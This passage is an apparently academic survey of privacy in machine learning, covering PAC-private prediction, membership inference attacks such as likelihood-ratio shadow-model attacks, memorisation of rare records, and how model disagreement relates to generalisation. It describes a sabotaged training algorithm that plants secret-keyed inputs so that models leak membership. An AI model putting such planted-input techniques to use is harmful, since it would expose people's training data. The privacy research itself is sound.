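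*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) sets out the general technique. During training, the curator tracks a range for each parameter that contains every value it could have reached if up to k records had changed. After training, the curator checks whether any parameters within these ranges would give a different label. If none would, the label has a certified margin of at least k. The curator can use this margin as PATE uses a wide margin in its teachers' vote, but it comes from the stability of a single model trained on all the data.

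The certificate weakens as the ranges widen, and the ranges must allow for the worst combination of changes at every training step. They can therefore widen until they exclude nothing, even if the network is stable. *Abstract Gradient Training* also acknowledges that private prediction has in practice given a worse balance of privacy and accuracy than adding noise during training, and that audits have found its privacy analyses loose. The paper's tighter bounds are meant to narrow that gap, and *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (2026) continues the work.

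## Third view: agreement on average does not protect unusual records

Disjoint teachers and certificates reduce accuracy because they have to protect every record, even the most unusual. Measuring stability sacrifices less accuracy, but the usual measures are averages, which show that a typical model barely changes when a typical record is removed from its training data. According to the third view, these averages are a poor guide to the risk for the few people whose records are unlike anyone else's.

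### One very rich person in a small group

*The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) criticises definitions of privacy that assume the data come from a distribution and fit the noise to the effect of a typical record. The mean of n values has infinite worst-case sensitivity, because a single value could be arbitrarily large. Under such a definition, a little noise can still seem enough if the values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, because swapping one random value for another moves the mean by only about σ/n.

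One example from Steinke and Ullman is the average wealth of a hundred Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19. If the average is above a billion dollars, Jeff Bezos is probably among them. Noise that would hide an ordinary employee would not hide him. Steinke and Ullman admit that the example is contrived, since nobody should take the plain mean of such skewed data, but they point out that a leak, unlike a bad estimate, can't be undone.

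Average-case privacy can also fail when the data are exactly as assumed. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 features and one secret label for each of 100 people, with every value set to +1 or −1 by a separate coin flip. An analyst may ask for a weighted sum of the correlations between the features and the secret label. If the analyst picks weights of +1 and −1 without looking at the data, one person typically shifts the sum by about 100. But an attacker who already knows one person's features can use them as the weights. That person then contributes +10,000 or −10,000, depending on their secret label, while the other 99 people together contribute random variation of only about 1,000, so adding noise on a scale of 100 does not hide the label. For genetic data, a relative's genome might be close enough to serve as the weights.

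Steinke and Ullman conclude that a distributional assumption in a definition of privacy is an assumption about what the attacker knows. Such an assumption may be reasonable for analysing the data but unsafe for protecting them.

### Stable algorithms that leak

In machine learning, the usual average is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analyses what this gap implies for membership inference. In the paper's game, the attacker receives a record that is equally likely to come from the training data or fresh from the population, and has to tell which. The attacker's advantage is the rate of correct "member" guesses minus the rate of false ones.

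A simple attacker looks at the model's loss on the record, a measure of its error, and guesses "not a member" with a probability proportional to that loss. The attacker's advantage is exactly the average generalisation gap divided by the largest possible loss, so a large gap guarantees a leak. For example, if a classifier labels all its training data correctly but only 90% of new data, the advantage is 10 percentage points.

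A small gap does not guarantee privacy, because other attacks may do better. Yeom and colleagues prove this by constructing a training algorithm that shares secret keys with the attacker. For each training record, the algorithm uses the keys to generate strange-looking inputs and an arbitrary answer to each. It then produces a model that gives these answers to these inputs and otherwise behaves normally. To test whether someone's record was in the training data, the attacker computes the matching inputs and checks the model's answers. With enough keys, the attacker is almost never wrong. New data almost never include the special inputs, so the model generalises about as well as before, and the algorithm is nearly as stable on average. Yeom and colleagues also trained deep image networks in a similar way, and the networks leaked membership with very little loss of accuracy.

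This attack needs sabotaged training code, so it shows only that average stability is not sufficient for privacy. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, attacked honestly trained models whose training and test accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. They targeted only records with few or no close neighbours, judging closeness by how other models represented each record. For each target, they trained reference models without it, and guessed that the record was in the attacked model's training data if that model's loss on it was unusually low compared with the reference models' losses.

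| Data | Records attacked | Correct among "member" guesses | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 of 20,000 | 93% | 74% |
| Breast cancer samples | 5 of 200 | 89% | 3% |
| Census records (Adult) | 13 of 20,000 | 74% | 5% |

The result is strong for the digits but weak for the other two datasets, where it rests on 8 and 34 correct guesses. On the digits, training for a tenth as many steps cut the share of targeted members that the attack found from 74% to 6%, although the gap between training and test accuracy was about one point in both cases.

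For one census record, asking the model about the record itself revealed nothing at the strictest setting. Asking about 15 other inputs, chosen because the record influenced the model's answers to them, identified the record in 14% of the models trained on it, with no false alarms. A curator therefore cannot protect people just by refusing questions about their own records.

### Why accurate models memorise rare cases

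Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for many kinds of data a model has to memorise to be accurate, so better training may not remove memorisation. He defines the memorisation of a record as the probability that the model predicts its label correctly after training on the whole dataset, minus the same probability after training without that record. A value near 1 means the model gets the record right only because it was trained on that record.

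Averaged over the training data, memorisation equals the expected generalisation gap, so a model with a small gap can still seriously expose some records. If a model has 10,000 training records and a gap of one percentage point, it could have fully memorised a hundred of those records and nothing about the rest.

Feldman's argument starts from the many small subpopulations in natural data, such as photographs of a rare bird from an odd angle. A dataset of n records will include many subpopulations with a single example. Some are so rare that another case will hardly ever appear, so memorising the example is useless. Others make up about one record in n, and memorising the example helps with all future cases of that kind. The learner cannot tell the two apart from a single example, so it has to memorise both or lose the useful ones.

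In the basic version of his model, where the labels contain no errors, this becomes a lower bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that the dataset contains exactly one example of it. Feldman considers 50,000 records and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimal rate, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes.

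The bound matters only if a model cannot work out a rare case from the other data, since otherwise it does not need to memorise that case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that reaches a similar conclusion using mutual information, but notes that it is unclear how far these theoretical settings extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help models deal with new combinations of rare features.

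### Training thousands of models to find the memorised records

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so that every record was in many subsets and missing from many others. This avoided the millions of training runs needed to remove each record in turn and retrain. To estimate a record's memorisation, they took the share of models trained with it that labelled it correctly and subtracted the share of models trained without it that did.

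They also searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in a hundred classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Models trained | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
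| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend on a single training image, as the theory predicts. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. On CIFAR-100, removing only the training images in the pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of that loss came from the 888 affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

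Some of this benefit is an artefact of the dataset, since the strongest pairs are mostly near-duplicates or photographs from one series, which would be less common in carefully collected data. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those showed similar objects in different photographs. Memorisation hardly mattered on MNIST, which has many examples of each digit and little variety.

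### An attack that treats each record separately

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned this kind of comparison into an attack. They describe two hypothetical attackers with the same average success rate. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Only the first is dangerous, so they measure how many members an attack finds while mislabeling almost no non-members as members.

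In the likelihood-ratio attack, the attacker trains many "shadow" models on random halves of a dataset. For each record, the attacker collects the confidence of the models trained on it and of those trained without it, fits a bell curve to each group, and checks which curve better fits the confidence of the model under attack. A single loss threshold for all records would miss that a low loss is normal for an easy image but suggests that a strange one was in the training data.

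Against a CIFAR-10 model, an older attack that used a single threshold was right 59.4% of the time but found no members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The likelihood-ratio attack was right only slightly more often, 63.8% of the time, but found 8.4% of the members at that false-alarm rate. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, it would correctly identify 2,100 members and wrongly flag 25 non-members.

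Carlini and colleagues also found that one model could be a hundred times as vulnerable as another with an identical gap between training and test accuracy. Among the models they compared, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to attack. To see which records were most exposed, they added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in the training data. Models trained with a typical image treated it almost the same as models trained without it. The difference was larger for images from another source and largest for images with deliberately wrong labels.

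However, these attacks use the model's confidence scores. A curator who releases only labels hides much of that information, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks that use only labels can identify members as reliably.

### The reply: disagreement reveals the memorised records too

A defender of the first view can accept all these findings. The likelihood-ratio attack succeeds when models trained on a record behave differently on it from models that were not, and a PAC-private curator measures that difference. The 128 models of Zhu and colleagues have the same design as the attacker's shadow models.

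The more the curator's models memorise a record, the more noise a query about it can require. If the record's memorisation value across the 128 models is m, at least 64m of them must dissent on that query. At m = 0.25, that minimum is 16 models. With 16 dissenting, two possible labels and a budget of 2⁻⁸ nats, the noise changes the secret model's label about 45% of the time. At m = 1, the vote is 64–64, which requires the most noise of any vote between two labels.

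The same reply covers the earlier examples. If Yeom and colleagues' sabotaged algorithm trained the 128 models, the 64 that saw a record would give the planted answer to its special input, and the curator would see a split vote. If a person worth $100 billion is in half of the possible groups of a hundred people, the averages of groups with and without that person differ by about $1 billion. At a budget of 2⁻⁸ nats, the rule adds noise with a standard deviation of about $5.7 billion, which hides the billionaire's presence but also makes the published average useless.

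The guarantee also applies to every individual in the pool at once, not just on average, as Zhu and colleagues point out. With one answer at 2⁻⁸ nats, no attacker can be right about any given person's membership more than 54.4% of the time, so Carlini and colleagues' first imaginary attacker could not exist. A later section describes an experiment with planted text that tests this reply for generated answers.

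The guarantee still averages over the random choice of subset and over the noise. Liu (2025), in *Worst-Case Privacy*, also objects to such averages. He assumes that a way of releasing information that violates a privacy standard is unacceptable even if it is used only rarely. Together with one standard technical condition, this implies that a measure of privacy loss must take the maximum over the possible outputs, whereas mutual information takes an average. The later section on what the guarantee keeps secret covers how much a rare output could reveal.

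### Records that the random draw leaves out

The reply works only for records whose presence varies from subset to subset. If the billionaire is in every possible group, all the averages are high and similar, so the curator adds little noise. The published figure then reveals the billionaire's presence, just as it did in Steinke and Ullman's example. The PAC guarantee doesn't cover this case because it treats that presence as known from the start.

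A curator could make this mistake by training one network on the whole pool and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, which looks like a sensible way to avoid training 128 large networks. Feldman and Zhang tried this shortcut on CIFAR-100 as a faster way to measure memorisation. It cut training time by a factor of 720, but the number of training images with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. Test accuracy was 75.8%, higher than the 72.3% for networks trained from scratch on 70% of the data.

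By the curator's measurements, these models would look cheaper to train, more accurate and far more stable. But Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorisation was already in the shared layers, which had been trained on every image. Those layers are the same in all the models, so they cause no disagreement and the curator adds no noise for them. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by requiring every step of training, including the choice of settings, to depend only on the secret subset. The guarantee holds only if the curator meets that condition, and measuring agreement cannot detect a breach.

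Steinke and Ullman's point about the attacker's knowledge also applies to the scheme of Zhu and colleagues, where a fully informed attacker knows the list of 128 subsets. Each time the attacker learns one person's membership from another source, they can rule out about half of the remaining subsets. After ten people, usually only one subset is left, so the attacker knows everyone's membership without querying the model. If the curator had included each record by an independent coin flip, learning the membership of ten people would reveal nothing about the eleventh, but calculating the noise exactly would be infeasible.

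Partial knowledge also raises the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the secret down to two of 128 possible subsets, and on some input the model trained on one of them gives a different answer from the other 127 models. At a budget of 2⁻⁸ nats, one answer then lets the attacker pick the right subset 69% of the time, because the curator set the noise for an attacker who still considered all 128 possible. Differential privacy covers such attackers, but it doesn't by itself determine their final chance of success. *Beyond the Worst Case* (Swanberg et al., 2025) found that when the data are not uniform, the absolute risk under differential privacy depends heavily on how likely the attacker was to succeed beforehand.

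### Who receives the random answers

Even where the reply holds, the protection comes from giving unusual people worse answers. The table shows the chance of a correct label when the models split between two labels and the majority, if there is one, is right.

| Vote | Secret model without noise | With noise at 2⁻⁸ | With noise at 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128–0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 127–1 | 99% | 69% | 50% |
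| 120–8 | 94% | 56% | 50% |
| 112–16 | 88% | 54% | 50% |
| 64–64 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The noise does not lower accuracy in the last row, where a fully memorised record falls. Half of the possible secret models were trained without the record, so the secret model already had only a 50% chance of being right. A model trained on the whole pool would have answered correctly, so the lost accuracy there comes from training on half the data. The noise itself lowers accuracy most on cases that most models get right.

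The eight points of accuracy that Zhu and colleagues lost on CIFAR-10 at 2⁻³² all came from images on which at least one model disagreed with the rest, rather than being spread over all users. Feldman and Zhang's pairs give a rough idea of how many inputs must produce such disagreement because of memorisation alone. If a single training image changes accuracy on a test image by 15 points, about ten of the 128 models have to disagree with the rest. At least 8.88% of CIFAR-100 test images were affected this much by a single training image, assuming that the results for models trained on 70% subsets carry over to models trained on halves.

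A better noise rule could not avoid this loss entirely. An attacker can always ask about a person's record and guess "member" if the answer is correct, so any limit on membership inference also limits how much memorisation can improve the released answers. At 2⁻⁸ nats, having a record in the secret subset can raise the chance of a correct answer about it by at most about 9 percentage points. At 2⁻³² nats, the limit is about 0.002 points. Feldman's theorem concerns learners that limit memorisation on every dataset, so it does not apply directly to this average, but the conflict is the same. When only memorisation would give the right answer, a curator cannot both give that answer reliably and hide whether the record was used.

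Feldman calculates how much limiting memorisation can raise the error in different groups. He compares a group of 50,000 records with one of 10,000, each with 5,000 subpopulations and ten possible labels. Limiting memorisation to one half raises the error by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller. Differential privacy for labels at ε ≈ 1.8 has the same effect. In a group as large as the first but with five times as many subpopulations, the error rises by about 3.1 points, so the effect depends on the variety within a group as well as its size.

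These figures come from a model, but Feldman cites experiments with similar results. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that differentially private training reduces accuracy more for smaller groups. Hooker and colleagues found that compressing models, which also limits memorisation, reduces accuracy unevenly. In both cases the error rose most on atypical examples. Neither experiment tested PAC-private prediction, where the loss of accuracy depends on which inputs the models disagree on.

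Random answers also create a fairness problem that accuracy figures don't measure. On a 112–16 vote at 2⁻⁸, two people who submit identical cases would receive different labels about half the time, unless the curator reuses the first answer. Without noise, the secret model would give both the same label. If the label decides a loan or a medical referral, people with unusual cases bear a risk that people with ordinary cases do not.

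Feldman suggests using different privacy settings for different groups to even out the loss of accuracy. Smaller or more varied groups, whose records are often the easiest to identify, would get weaker protection. He adds the condition that the gain in accuracy must justify the extra risk to their privacy.

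## Does good generalisation make models agree?

Random answers on disputed inputs would matter less if better models disagreed on fewer inputs, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that they do. They use the subsampling gap as a rough indicator. This is the accuracy lost by training on a random half of the pool instead of all of it. They argue that if the gap is small, half the pool represents the population well and the model generalises beyond its training data. Models trained on different halves should then learn similar decision boundaries (the lines that separate one class from another), so the curator should need little noise.

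This argument conflates several properties. People say a model generalises well if it is about as accurate on new data as on its training data, or if it is highly accurate on new data. A small subsampling gap means only that doubling the amount of data would hardly raise accuracy. All three properties concern averages, and none compares one model's predictions with another's. Two models that each label 90% of film reviews correctly could disagree on anywhere from none to 20% of the reviews.

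### Low leakage limits overfitting

The proven link between privacy and generalisation runs in the opposite direction to the one Zhu and colleagues need. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, showed that an algorithm cannot overfit much if its output carries little information about its training data. For n records drawn independently from one distribution, and a loss between 0 and 1,

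|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √(I(S; W) / (2n)),

where S is the training data and W the trained model. The proof resembles the one behind PAC privacy's limit on attackers, with the model's loss in place of the attacker's success rate.

This bound is often useless for real models, because the weights can identify the training data exactly, which can make the mutual information infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid the problem by fixing a pool of 2n records in n pairs and flipping a coin to choose one record from each pair. This setup is almost the same as the membership game of the first view. Only the coin flips are secret, so the model can leak at most n · log 2 nats of information about them. If it leaks I nats, the generalisation gap is at most √(2I/n).

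Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, measure the information in the model's predictions on the 2n records instead of in its weights. Networks with quite different weights can give the same answers, so the predictions never carry more information than the weights and often carry much less. The resulting bounds were informative for some real neural networks. Private prediction also takes advantage of this difference in information between predictions and weights.

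Xiao and Devadas prove a version for PAC privacy, in which the secret dataset is drawn uniformly from a finite list. If no attacker's advantage at identifying it, measured as a KL divergence, exceeds v, then the average loss on the secret dataset and on a fresh draw from the list differ by at most √(v/2). For v = 2⁻⁸ that is 4.4 percentage points. The theorem applies to whatever the curator releases, including the noise. The noisy answers can satisfy the bound even if the hidden model overfits badly, so a service's privacy isn't evidence that its model generalises.

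These bounds also show that a generalisation guarantee is much weaker than a privacy guarantee. With 25,000 pairs, Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound guarantees a gap below five percentage points if the model leaks no more than 31 nats about the coin flips. That is the information in 45 coin flips, so the model could reveal outright which record it had used in 45 of the pairs. A privacy budget of 2⁻⁸ nats would allow only 1/8,000 as much leakage.

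### Why the reverse fails

Yeom and colleagues' sabotaged algorithm showed that a small generalisation error does not imply privacy. Xiao and Devadas make the same point with the average of a random subset. This average approaches the population's true mean as the subset grows, but it can still identify the records in the subset.

They add that a small error does help when training brings every model close to the population optimum, the best model for the whole population. Each model may still reveal which subset it was trained on, but the models are so close together that a little noise hides their differences. If every possible output is a number within r of the optimum, the variance across subsets is at most r², so noise with variance r²/(2B) is enough under the first view's rule. Halving r cuts that noise variance to a quarter.

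Models trained on different subsets can disagree even when each has only a small gap between training and test accuracy. Suppose two blood tests predict a disease equally well, and a simple model uses only one of them. Chance variation in the training subset determines which test the model uses. All the models are equally accurate on new patients and none overfits, but models that use different tests disagree on every patient whose two test results conflict.

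Models that give similar scores can still disagree on labels. If the best possible model gives an input a score of 0.501 for one of two classes, other models' scores could be within 0.01 of that and still fall on either side of the 0.5 boundary. So agreement on hard labels depends on how many inputs are near the boundary as well as how close the models' scores are.

### Six datasets

Zhu and colleagues tested their idea on two tables of personal data, two image sets and two text sets. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost by training on half the pool, and how many more they lost to noise at a budget of 2⁻³² nats per answer. The last column is the loss from noise divided by the secret model's lead in accuracy over uniform random guessing.

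| Dataset | Classes | Subsampling gap | Further loss from noise | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 4% |
| Bank Marketing | 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3% |
| AG News | 4 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9% |
| IMDb reviews | 2 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6.2 | 21.7 | 28% |

When both losses are measured in points, they rank the datasets in almost the same order, with only AG News and CIFAR-10 swapped. Ranking by the last column instead makes every dataset swap places with a neighbour, but the two tables of personal data still lose the least and IMDb and CIFAR-100 the most, so a large gap is a reasonable warning sign.

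The subsampling gap is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost to noise. For each point of gap, noise lowers accuracy by 3.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.6 points on AG News. On IMDb the gap is only two points, but noise removes almost half of the model's advantage over random guessing.

Six datasets are also too few to show what causes the pattern. Zhu and colleagues attribute the good results on personal data to simpler tasks and abundant data. But AG News has 120,000 training records, three times as many as Census Income, and loses eight times as much accuracy to noise. The team also used boosted decision trees for the two tables of personal data, with regularisation chosen by cross-validation, and neural networks for everything else. They trained the text networks from scratch, using only about 12,500 reviews for each IMDb network. Any of these differences could explain some of the pattern.

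The most revealing pair is Census Income and IMDb. Before noise, the secret model is right 87.2% of the time on the first and 85.1% on the second, yet noise costs 1.3 points on one and 16.0 on the other. At this budget, the noise turns every disputed answer in a two-class task into a coin flip, so the accuracy figures put limits on how many inputs the models disputed:

- On IMDb, the coin flips cost 16 points. Even if the secret model had been right on every disputed review, coin flips would have lost only half of those answers. The models must therefore have disputed at least 32% of the reviews.
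- On Census Income, the private answers are right 85.8% of the time, 35.8 points better than a coin flip. Only unanimous answers contribute to that lead, and each percentage point of them adds at most half a point. The models must have been unanimous on at least 72% of the records, so they disputed at most 28%.

The census models thus agreed more often than the IMDb models despite similar error rates. The most likely reason is that the census models share many of their errors. This is an inference from the accuracy figures, which don't include the votes. Suppose that 20% of people with a certain profile earn more than $50,000, and the data doesn't distinguish them from the rest. The best possible model answers "no" for everyone with that profile. If all 128 models come close to it, they all answer "no" and are wrong about the same 20%. Such errors lower accuracy but don't require added noise,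 because they don't depend on which subset the curator used.

Another possible explanation is that the secret model was right only slightly more than half the time on the disputed census records. Replacing its answers with coin flips would then reduce accuracy only slightly, even if there were many such records. Both explanations may be partly true.

For predictions that are single numbers, Sridhar, Zhu and Devadas, in *Privacy-Conscious Algorithm Design via PAC Privacy*, give the exact relation between error and noise. Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three terms: the squared bias (how far the average prediction, over all training subsets, is from the truth), the variance across subsets, and an irreducible error that no model can remove. PAC-private noise adds the variance again, multiplied by 1/(2B), so the total becomes

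bias² + (1 + 1/(2B)) · variance + irreducible error.

At a budget of 2⁻⁸ nats, the variance counts 129 times, while the bias and the irreducible error each count once. Better generalisation therefore reduces the noise only if it comes from lower variance. Adding a useful new column to the census data might correct many shared errors without making the models agree more often. Hard labels follow a different formula, but shared errors don't increase the noise they need either.

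### When disagreement equals test error

For many neural networks, disagreement and error are almost equal. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image networks and measured how often the two gave different labels to the same test image. This rate was close to the networks' test error, although measuring it requires no correct labels. Nakkiran and Bansal had noticed the same thing in 2020 for networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues found that it also holds when both networks use the same data and differ only in the random choices made during training.

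Their explanation relies on calibration. An ensemble of models is calibrated if its vote shares match real frequencies, so that of the images that 80% of the models label "cat", 80% are cats. With two classes, two models picked at random disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A model picked at random is wrong if it answers "cat" and the image is not a cat, or if it answers "not cat" and the image is a cat, which also has a probability of 32%. For any vote share p, both probabilities are 2p(1 − p).

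That is also the variance of a vote between two labels under the first view's rule. So if an ensemble is calibrated, the average variance the curator has to hide equals the models' average error, and any improvement in accuracy reduces the variance by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues' claim would then be true almost by definition.

The models in the census example all give the same wrong answer for 20% of people, which a calibrated ensemble never does. The equality instead fits models that each copy the label of the most similar person in their training subset. For people with the same profile, such a model answers "yes" 20% of the time, depending on its subset. It is wrong 32% of the time, and two such models disagree 32% of the time. Replacing this method with the best rule lowers the error to 20% and the disagreement to zero. Accuracy and privacy both improve here because the better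 model no longer depends on who happened to be in its subset.

The accuracy figures give some indication of which description fits each dataset. If the census models were calibrated, all their errors would fall on disputed records. Given the losses in the table, they would then have to dispute 28% of the records, with votes split about 65 to 35 on average, and be right about all the rest. That is hard to believe of income data. For IMDb, the same calculation gives disputed votes on 62% of the reviews, split about 86 to 14 on average, which is much more plausible.

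Average disagreement is also a poor guide to how often the models are unanimous, which is what matters on a tight budget. Suppose two models picked at random from the 128 disagree on 1% of inputs. If the 128 split evenly whenever they aren't unanimous, they are split on about 2% of inputs. If only one model differs from the rest each time, they are split on 64%. With a budget of 2⁻³² nats, the curator would keep nearly all of the model's answers in the first case and lose most of them to noise in the second.

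Later work has made the equality look less general. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that checking calibration requires the labels that the method was supposed to do without. They also found that calibration gets worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, derive accuracy and agreement without assuming calibration, by modelling which features each network learns and which features each input contains. Their theory reproduces the equality in some cases, but they also use it to construct natural data distributions where the equality fails.

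### Wide networks draw similar boundaries

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, looked at decision boundaries directly. They took flat slices through the space of possible images, each passing through three real images, and coloured every point by the class a network predicted there. They measured how much of each slice two networks coloured the same way.

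Networks of the same design usually produced similar maps when trained twice. The match was closest for wide networks, which have many units in each layer, but very narrow networks also reproduced their boundaries well. At intermediate widths, near the point where a network can only just fit all its training data, the boundaries broke into many small fragments that differed between runs.

This partly supports Zhu and colleagues, who use a wide image network. The narrow networks also agree, but because they are too simple to follow the details of any training set. They all learn the same crude boundary and are less accurate. A curator therefore could not tell a narrow network from a wide one by agreement alone.

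The experiment changed the random seed, while a PAC-private curator fixes the seed and changes the data. A network may be insensitive to its starting weights and still depend on a rare record, as the memorisation experiments under the third view showed. Overlap between regions is also an average over points, so we can infer little from it about whether 128 models would all agree on a particular image.

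### Removing differences that do not matter

A curator can increase agreement by changing the algorithm. *PAC-Private Algorithms* (Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas, 2024) applies PAC privacy to k-means clustering, support vector machines, principal component analysis and random forests, and modifies all four to make their outputs more stable. In this setting the curator publishes the fitted result itself, such as the cluster centres, and not just answers to queries.

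Some of the instability in such results comes only from how they are presented. K-means returns a list of cluster centres in arbitrary order. Suppose every subset gives the same two centres, at 0 and 10, but half of the runs list 0 first and half list 10 first. The variance between the two lists is 50, so at a budget of 2⁻² nats the rule adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, as large as the distance between the centres. If the curator sorts each list before release, the lists are identical and need no noise, and the clustering is just as useful.

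*Private Linear Regression with Differential Privacy and PAC Privacy* (Yang, 2024) calls such differences "superficial" and notes that removing them works best for methods like k-means. Random forests need more work because the curator has to fix in advance which features each tree may split on, so that all the trees have the same structure, and use regularisation and extra artificial data to make them stable. Unlike sorting a list, these changes alter the model itself.

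Publishing predictions avoids many of these differences. If two neural networks have the same hidden units in a different order, their weights look unrelated, but they give the same answer to every query. This is one reason to measure agreement on outputs instead of weights.

Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas also fit the noise to the directions in which the output varies. Xiao and Devadas compared ways of setting the noise for the average of a random half of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, with a budget of one nat. Noise of equal strength in every direction had an average length of 3.94, compared with 0.28 for noise fitted to each direction separately and 17.7 for noise set by a worst-case bound. One nat is too loose a budget to limit membership inference at all, since revealing whether one person is in a random half takes only 0.69 nats, but the ratios between these methods stay about the same at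 tighter budgets.

Estimating the noise in each direction used to be slow because the curator had to measure how every pair of output entries varied together. According to MIT's *New method efficiently safeguards sensitive AI training data* (2025), the newer method needs only the variances and takes about a tenth as many trial runs.

In a larger test, Xiao and Devadas released all 24,790 weights of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With a privacy budget of one nat, the noise lowered the network's accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. This loss is modest for publishing a whole model, but this budget, too, gives no protection against membership inference.

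The usual way to reduce the remaining instability is regularisation, which penalises complicated models. Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas report that regularisation reduced the noise with only a small loss of accuracy. Yang found it essential for private linear regression, though on datasets of only 24, 103 and 201 records, where a single record can easily change the fit. Mayuri Sridhar told MIT that with a better algorithm "you can essentially get privacy for free", but she also said the open question is when this happens.

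### Choosing the model for the noise

Part of the answer is that the model with the lowest error before noise is generally not the one with the lowest error after it, because the noise makes variance count 1 + 1/(2B) times. Suppose raising a setting θ makes a model simpler, with a squared bias of θ and a variance of 1/θ. Without privacy, the best choice is θ = 1, for a total error of 2. At a budget of B = 2⁻⁸ nats, variance counts 129 times, and the same model has an error of 130. Raising θ to about 11.4 reduces the error to 22.7, although this simpler model would have been a bad choice without noise.

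In *Privacy-Conscious Algorithm Design*, Sridhar and colleagues work this out for ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty λ that pulls the coefficients towards zero. For one coefficient w and measurement noise of variance σ², the best penalty without privacy is σ²/w². With a privacy budget B it is approximately

λ = (1 + 1/(2B)) · σ²/w²,

which at 2⁻⁸ nats is 129 times as large. The benefit depends on the strength of the signal. If the data determine the coefficient almost perfectly, there is little variance to remove and both penalties work well. If the data contain almost no signal, both fail. In between, joint tuning can reduce the error in the coefficient more than fortyfold at 2⁻¹⁰ nats.

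They tested the method on ratings of red and white wines and on Californian house prices. The table gives the mean squared error when they chose the penalty before adding noise and when they chose it to account for the noise. They used a rough guess at the signal strength because a curator would not know the true value. The last column gives the approximate error from predicting the average for every wine or house, which equals the variance of the ratings or prices.

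| Data | No privacy | 2⁻² nats: chosen before noise | 2⁻² nats: chosen for noise | 2⁻¹⁰ nats: chosen before noise | 2⁻¹⁰ nats: chosen for noise | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 32.28 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| White wine | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 15.23 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Housing | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 16.36 | 1.17 | 1.33 |

At the looser budget, joint tuning gives a small but real improvement, and on the housing data the private model is almost as good as the one without privacy. At the tighter budget, joint tuning avoids very poor results on all three datasets. On the wine data, however, it does this with a penalty so large that the coefficients are close to zero and the model predicts almost the same rating for every wine.

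A constant predictor is perfectly stable because it gives the same answer whatever subset it is trained on. It therefore leaks nothing, needs no noise and has no generalisation gap, but it cannot tell one wine from another. As the privacy budget shrinks, the models that do best under the formula become more like the constant predictor, so a private model's error is hard to interpret without the constant predictor's error for comparison.

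Their second method, gradient descent, improves a model in many small steps and adds noise to each one. Smaller steps let less noise into the model but make slower progress, so the best step size depends on the budget. With a total budget of 2⁻⁶ nats, choosing a step size to suit the noise raised accuracy from 67% to 83% at telling handwritten zeros from sevens, and from 56% to 60% at telling sevens from nines. In the main experiments, they draw a new secret subset at every step, which makes the attacker's task harder than hiding one fixed subset. They report that the results hardly change with a fixed subset.

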